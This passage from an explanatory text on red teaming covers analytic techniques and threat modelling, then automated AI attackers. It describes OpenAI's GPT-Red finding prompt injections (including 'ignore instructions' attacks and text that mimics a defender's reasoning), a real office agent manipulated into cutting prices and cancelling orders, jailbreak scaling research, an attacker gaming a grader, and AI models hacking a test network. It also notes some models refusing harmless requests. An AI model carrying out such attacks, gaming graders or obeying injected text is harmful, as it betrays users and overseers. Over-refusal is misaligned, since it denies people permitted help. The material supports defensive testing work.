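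In a related method called dialectical inquiry, two groups build rival plans from opposite assumptions and then debate them. Half of the red team might assume that the thief comes from outside, and the other half that the thief works in the building. This takes longer than appointing a devil's advocate, but it gives the group another plan to turn to if it abandons the first, which an advocate who only attacks does not provide.

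### Weighing rival explanations

Techniques that make people think of more dangers can also make them see dangers that aren't there. A UK Ministry of Defence handbook cites Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that the government had presented intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction with unjustified certainty. The handbook argues that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis. That would have required a technique that could lower an estimate of the adversary as well as raise it.

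Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to work in both directions. Richards Heuer, the former CIA officer who described mirror-imaging, developed it for intelligence analysts. They list all the explanations they can think of, then all the evidence, and mark whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, they check which pieces of evidence the conclusion depends on.

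Suppose a security manager at the head office is wondering about a cleaner who started three weeks ago.

| Evidence | Honest recruit | Thief after laptops | Thief after contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asked to work on the sixth floor | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| She is often the last to leave | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Laptops left on desks are still there | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
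| Her references were good | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Pieces of evidence against | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The table helps by making the manager consider a thief who ignores laptops and by showing that only the references count against that explanation. The manager should therefore find out how carefully the cleaning firm checked them.

But counting inconsistencies ignores how much more likely each piece of evidence is under one explanation than another. Honest cleaners sometimes ask for a particular floor, so the request is consistent with honesty, but it may be ten times as likely from a thief who wants the contracts. If staying late is five times as likely from such a thief, the untouched laptops are equally likely either way, and good references are half as likely, then together the evidence multiplies the odds of a contract thief by 10 × 5 × 1 × 0.5 = 25. If one recruit in 1,000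 is a contract thief, the chance that this recruit is one rises from 0.1% to about 2.4%.

She is still almost certainly honest, so the table is right about which explanation is most likely. But the evidence has made the dangerous explanation about 25 times as likely as before, while judging by the totals, it has become less likely. For a defender, a 2.4% chance of losing the contracts may well justify calling a former employer. A table like this would also have hidden the combined weight of the signs that reached Israeli officers the night before Hamas's attack.

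Analysts can reduce the problem by replacing "consistent" and "inconsistent" with estimates of how much more likely each piece of evidence is under one explanation than another. They then have to defend their estimates and allow for evidence that overlaps. For example, a cleaner who asks for the sixth floor because it is the largest will also tend to finish last, so the two observations are not independent. Analysts still can't use the table to weigh an explanation that nobody has listed. If a team had never thought of thieves among the cleaners, its table would have had one or two fewer columns, and nothing in it would have shown the omission.

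### Playing the other side

A red team can predict what an opponent will do by thinking about the opponent's position or by having people act out both sides. Thinking is easier, but it gives the team no new knowledge. In the Oklahoma hostage experiment, students assigned to be guerrillas made much the same forecasts as students in other roles.

A tester who works alone has to guess how each side will respond to the other. If a conflict has four exchanges and the tester has an independent 70% chance of guessing each one correctly, the chance of guessing all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. In a role-play, another person decides each reply and may do something the tester would never have predicted. In Millennium Challenge, for example, an officer who drafted blue's ultimatum alone could easily have missed that it gave Van Riper a reason to strike first.

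Role-players can also make the prediction less accurate. They may be more aggressive than real leaders because nobody will die, or more cooperative because they will have lunch together afterwards. An organiser should therefore run the same conflict with several groups and count how often each outcome occurs. If four groups out of five reach the same decision, that decision deserves more weight than the outcome of the most dramatic game.

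To test whether role-play improves forecasts, researchers need real conflicts that have already ended and that participants won't recognise. They also need to compare the results with guessing, since a random choice among four possible decisions will be right 25% of the time. The choice of conflicts also affects the results, because people tend to remember conflicts that ended surprisingly, and a collection of these will make ordinary expert forecasts look worse than they usually are.

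A role-play for the head office might take an afternoon. The cleaning firm's manager could hold an unscripted interview with a tester posing as a job applicant. The tester would learn which lies the manager questions and which she never thinks to check.

### Checklists, cards and villains

Software designers have their own techniques for finding possible attacks, which they call threat modelling. STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, takes its name from the initials of six kinds of threat:

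- spoofing, or pretending to be somebody else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying an action
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers that a user should not have

Designers draw a diagram of the system and go through the six kinds for each part of it. This is thorough only for the parts on the diagram. The head office's cleaners, for example, appear on none of the client's charts, so nobody would go through the six kinds for them. The fault-tree experiments suggest that people don't allow enough for what a diagram leaves out.

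Security Cards and Persona non Grata, by contrast, begin with the attacker. Security Cards is a deck that prompts a team to consider an attacker's motives, resources and methods, and how an attack could harm people. In Persona non Grata, designers invent a villain with specific goals and skills and work out how that person would abuse the system. A villain who is patient, has little money and needs one document from the sixth floor might well lead a team to think of the cleaning job. But a team may overlook attacks that none of its invented villains would try.

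Researchers usually compare such techniques by how many real threats people find, how many they miss and how many they report wrongly. These measures often conflict. Suppose experts have identified 40 threats to a system. One team uses a checklist and reports 20 threats, of which 16 are on the experts' list, so it has missed 60% of the threats and 20% of its reports are wrong. Another team draws cards and reports 50 threats, of which 24 are on the list, so it has missed 40% of the threats but 52% of its reports are wrong.

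If checking each report takes an hour, using the cards takes 30 more hours and finds eight more threats, or almost four hours per extra threat. A bank would probably accept the extra work, but a small charity might not. These figures are invented, but they show why a sponsor needs to know both the number of threats found and the share of reports that are correct.

The experts' list can also be incomplete. If the experts forgot the cleaners, a team that reports them will be marked wrong. This scoring favours techniques that help people think like the experts, although a red team is partly meant to find what the experts overlooked. Researchers can correct for this by having someone check each reported item that isn't on the list before marking it wrong.

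Bettin and colleagues suggest combining a premortem with a ready-made list of risks. The list may miss risks peculiar to a new project, while the premortem can find these but isn't guaranteed to find every risk. A team should probably write down its own ideas before opening the list, since people who see a list first tend to trust it.

### Catalogues of known attacks

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of methods that real intruders have used against computer systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups the methods by purpose, such as getting in, avoiding detection or stealing data, and records which known groups have used them. A red team can look up the group it wants to imitate and copy its methods.

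The catalogue helps a team that lacks ideas or has judged an attack unlikely. A client who says nobody would go to so much trouble has a weak argument if the catalogue lists groups that have. But the catalogue does not record how often they did it, so a method one group used once looks much like one that criminals use every day.

A catalogue of this kind also can't contain an attack that nobody has used, or one that no victim has noticed and reported. It leaves out local facts, such as a door that the cleaners prop open while the floor dries. If a red team tries 180 of 200 listed methods, it has covered 90% of the catalogue, but nobody knows what share of possible attacks it has covered. Managers who reward catalogue coverage will encourage testers to work through the list.

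Sinha and colleagues note that AI red teams lack formal procedures, while cybersecurity teams share frameworks for describing attackers and exchange reports about what those attackers are doing. They recommend treating an AI weakness that has no known fix as a class, and recording each specific attack as an example of it. A tester who did this would still list prompt injection as unresolved after one known injection stopped working. The researchers also want teams to estimate, before testing, how valuable each part of an AI system is and how likely an attacker is to exploit it. Critics of their approach think that AI is too different from ordinary software, and that borrowing the structure of cybersecurity could hold the field back while it is changing so quickly.

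### Getting somebody to act on the result

The US military learned that good analysis achieves little when nobody has to respond to it. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders blamed some planning failures on untested assumptions, for example about how capable the Iraqi security forces were. In 2004 the Army founded a school to teach planners to question such assumptions, and within a decade many of the military's regional and specialist commands were using its methods. Since the school closed in 2021, according to Gerber, many commands have kept the teams that imitate an enemy but disbanded those that challenged the command's own reasoning.

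Gerber's experience at US Central Command suggests that closing the school did not cause the whole problem. When the red team there questioned the plans for Afghanistan and Syria in 2013, the planners acknowledged that it might be right. But nobody had ordered them to prepare for the alternatives, they had no incentive to complicate their work, and no rule required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers. The team had thought of the danger and judged it well, but it still had trouble getting its warnings into the formal plans.

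Gerber wants to make red-team findings a compulsory part of the commander's decision, and to require planners to write down why they reject any of them. The proposal is modeled on a 2015 revision of the rules for American intelligence agencies, under which analysts must state their main assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they set those alternatives aside. The rule could become a formality if planners copied the same sentence into every plan, but later readers could at least check the reasons given. If a command rejected 40 warnings in five years and 15 of them came true, its next commander would have grounds to change how it handles warnings.

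The other proposals are about who does the work and when. All planners would learn to test assumptions, starting with a course that could be as short as two hours. Commands that constantly revise plans for major wars, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, would have permanent red teams, while others could bring in outside reviewers when needed. Each review of a plan would audit its main assumptions. Forecasts would prompt extra reviews between the scheduled ones. For instance, planners who assume that an allied army can hold out alone could ask forecasters every month how likely that is, and reopen the plan if the probability fell below 70%.

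Planners object that all this takes time and can sour relations within a staff. Gerber answers that a false assumption discovered during a war wastes far more time, and that criticism before a decision supports a commander rather than undermining one. The point about time is persuasive for assumptions that turn out to be false, but a staff also has to spend hours checking the many that are sound. Gerber, a former red-team member, doesn't compare commands with and without red teams, but recommends that the Defense Department study which arrangement works best.

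## Automated attackers

Structured techniques take hours that busy people resent spending. A program can run for those hours with little human effort, so developers increasingly use AI models to attack other AI models and computer networks.

Automation mostly solves the problem of giving up too soon. It also makes bad estimates of likelihood less harmful, because a team that can try every idea on its list doesn't have to rank them. Some attacker models refuse to attack, but developers can train them not to refuse. People still decide what the program should aim for and what it may access. If it can reach only the head office's network, it can't test physical theft, such as carrying a file out with the rubbish, however long it runs.

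### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI wrote that the automated attackers in its earlier research often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work. In July 2026 the company announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained mainly to find prompt injections. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, to keep its capabilities away from criminals.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the training method, self-play, in *GPT-Red*. The attacker, GPT-Red, trains against several defender models, which learn at the same time. Each round starts with an ordinary job for one defender, such as searching a company's files. The training system picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email or a web page, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender upload private data.

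GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did and revises the draft. Automatic checks reject the final version if it changes anything an outsider couldn't control, and GPT-Red gets no reward. If the attack passes, the defender resumes its job with the planted text in place. GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender does the harmful thing, and the defender gets one if it ignores the attack and finishes its job. The system then adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

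As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Early in training, it simply told defenders to ignore their instructions. Later, it wrote text that looked like the defenders' own reasoning, and they acted on it as if they had written it themselves.

Wallace and colleagues tested parts of this design separately. An attacker that revised its draft after each reply succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts. Attackers trained against a single defender tended to settle on a narrow set of methods. When the researchers trained an early version of the attacker against nine defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one often failed on another. A human red team that has tested the same client for years might narrow its methods in the same way.

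GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training in the models it sells.

### People against GPT-Red

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by rebuilding the scenarios from the late 2025 contest in which 464 competitors hid instructions in what an agent reads. The target was GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

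The human figure is probably an average over individual attacks, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. In the original contest, people broke even the most resistant model in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. If the figure is an average over attacks, the comparison is between a typical human attempt, including failed drafts, and GPT-Red's finished work. Someone with an independent 13% chance on each try would succeed at least once in 13 tries about 84% of the time (1 − 0.87¹³). Real tries are less independent, but persistence could still explain much of GPT-Red's lead over people.

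GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 could both test draft attacks on the target. GPT-Red chose to run more tests, but that doesn't explain all of its lead, because it also succeeded more often after the same number of tests. In another exercise, the two models attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Training therefore seems to have made GPT-Red more skilful as well as more persistent.

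In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported the opposite result, with people succeeding in all 29 shared scenarios and an automated search in only 20. The automated attacker has improved since then. The search used a general-purpose model to rewrite prompts, while GPT-Red started from a newer model and had practised on many targets. The scoring also differed, because the 2025 study credited people with a scenario if any of several hundred competitors succeeded. By that standard, people might still beat GPT-Red.

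Wallace and colleagues say their result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than human red teamers in general, because people may find kinds of attack that it doesn't. They also trained it less on conversations with several exchanges, attacks hidden in images, and jailbreaks that get a model to give forbidden advice.

GPT-Red has also succeeded outside a simulation. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulated copy. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. A thief would not normally have such a close copy, but might build a rough one.

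### A defender that trained on its attacker

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its other models harder to attack, and it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, less than 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI had switched off the extra safeguards its products add, so real attackers should find those products even harder to attack.

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI was testing its own model against the attacker that had helped train it. The result shows that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist GPT-Red, but not how well it would resist an attacker that uses other methods. GPT-5.6 also resisted every successful human attack from the contest, except one that the grader had misjudged. But those were old attacks that people had designed for other models.

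For some harder tests, the researchers kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say affect all their evaluations. Still, the 4% figure alone makes the defence look stronger than it is.

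In a more convincing test, another organisation would start from a different company's model and train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6. If that attacker also failed 96% of the time, OpenAI could be much more confident that the improvement was general.

### When the target is more capable than the attacker

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied how the outcome of an attack depends on the difference in ability between attacker and target. The researchers first retrained the attacking models on about 1,500 harmful examples so that none would refuse. They then tested more than 600 pairs of models, with 29 models as targets. The attackers used four jailbreak methods that imitate human testers, such as role-play or leading up to a request over several messages.

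Each attacker had up to 25 tries to get the target to answer each of 50 forbidden requests. The researchers measured general ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models were better attackers, and most were also harder to attack. Success fell quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions, the difference in ability is

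G = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

and the typical relationship the researchers found is

ln(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73G − 0.79

where S is the share of requests for which at least one try succeeds. When attacker and target have equal scores, G is zero and S is about 31%.

Panfilov and colleagues used this formula to forecast how human testers would do against stronger models, assuming a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The table applies the formula to four possible targets.

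| Target's exam score | Predicted share of requests broken by a person |
|---|---|
| 60% | 91% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If the forecast is right, a developer that uses the same human testers every year will see their success rate fall even if it doesn't improve its safeguards. The model would be safer against people like the testers. But an adversary may have a model as capable as the target, and the falling human success rate would be a misleading measure of the risk from that adversary.

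No people took part in the experiments, so the forecast rests on a large assumption. A multiple-choice exam is a crude measure of how well someone can trick a model. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters. People also use what they learn from one request in the next, but the four methods did not.

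The targets varied too. Four early models from Meta's Llama family resisted attacks much better than expected from their exam scores, probably because of heavy safety training. Some of them were also known for refusing harmless requests.

Panfilov and colleagues also warned that their formula might fail for a model trained specifically to attack. GPT-Red seems to be such a model. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so its general ability is probably similar, but it attacks much better. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous an attacker is from its exam results alone.

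People have also continued to break strong models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious request about hacking that OpenAI had given them. The researchers were specialists and may have used AI tools. For now, the forecast better supports giving human testers such tools than replacing them.

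### Blind spots that automation inherits

People decide where GPT-Red may plant its text and what counts as success. These decisions are a threat model, and GPT-Red will repeat any mistake in it thousands of times. During training, it could change either one item, such as a search result or email, or a small set of files. The training never required it to test whether the software around the defender was secure.

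An earlier test by the US government's CAISI shows what this can miss. CAISI's team found ordinary software flaws in an OpenAI agent and at first thought they were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. The team then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, which, according to OpenAI, worked about half the time and let them impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. An attacker restricted to planting text could at most have found the prompt injection, not the software flaws.

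Automatic grading can also lead red teams to overestimate attackers. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, the defender had instructions not to use emojis or similar symbols. An attacker model asked it to reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. The attacker earned its reward without finding a real weakness. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases like this. Unless somebody reads a sample of the attacks graded as successful, a developer may conclude that its model is weaker than it is.

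Running a hundred copies of GPT-Red doesn't help with a blind spot they all share. Models from different developers would probably miss different things, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

If four testers at the head office had never thought of the night cleaners as a thief's way to the sixth floor, asking a language model could well give them the idea, since its training data describes many burglaries. But the model would have no information about this crew's habits, so somebody would still have to go and observe them.

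### Adversaries with the same tools

Attackers can automate too, so any threat model that assumes hacking skill is scarce goes out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with a security firm's help. Unlike earlier networks, it had no route deliberately built in for the model to find.

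AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
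| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The attacker succeeded in all twelve runs, which puts its success rate on this network above about 78%, with 95% confidence. The network's builders had also underestimated the attacker. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The median run took 15 hours, and a company with good alarms might notice an intruder well before then. A member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would also have to get past its safeguards.

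These models still fail against the hardest targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". An organisation with exceptionally strong defences may therefore still need to worry mainly about rare human experts, perhaps assisted by AI.

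For most organisations, the low cost may matter more than the skill. At $168 a run, $10,000 pays for about 60 runs. Suppose a criminal aims each run at a different company, each much better defended than the test network, and each run has an independent 5% chance of success. At least one run would succeed about 95% of the time. The 5% figure is invented, but the example shows why a company can no longer assume it is too small to interest a skilled attacker.

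Criminals don't have free use of the strongest models, but they can download open-weight ones, which developers publish for anyone to run. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested in mid-November 2026, anyone could download a model of similar ability between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

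Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use software originally designed for red teaming, often with cheap open models. The agency says none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. A red team preparing for these attackers therefore needs to check how quickly the client fixes known flaws more than it needs to invent unusual attacks.

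A client can keep its threat model current by writing down and dating each assumption about what attackers can't do. In 2025, a small company might reasonably have assumed that no criminal gang could spend two days exploring its network by hand. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. The head office could rerun the automated tests within a week of such a model's release and reconsider which of the excluded systems, such as the old payroll server, would be the first target for a patient attacker that costs little to run.
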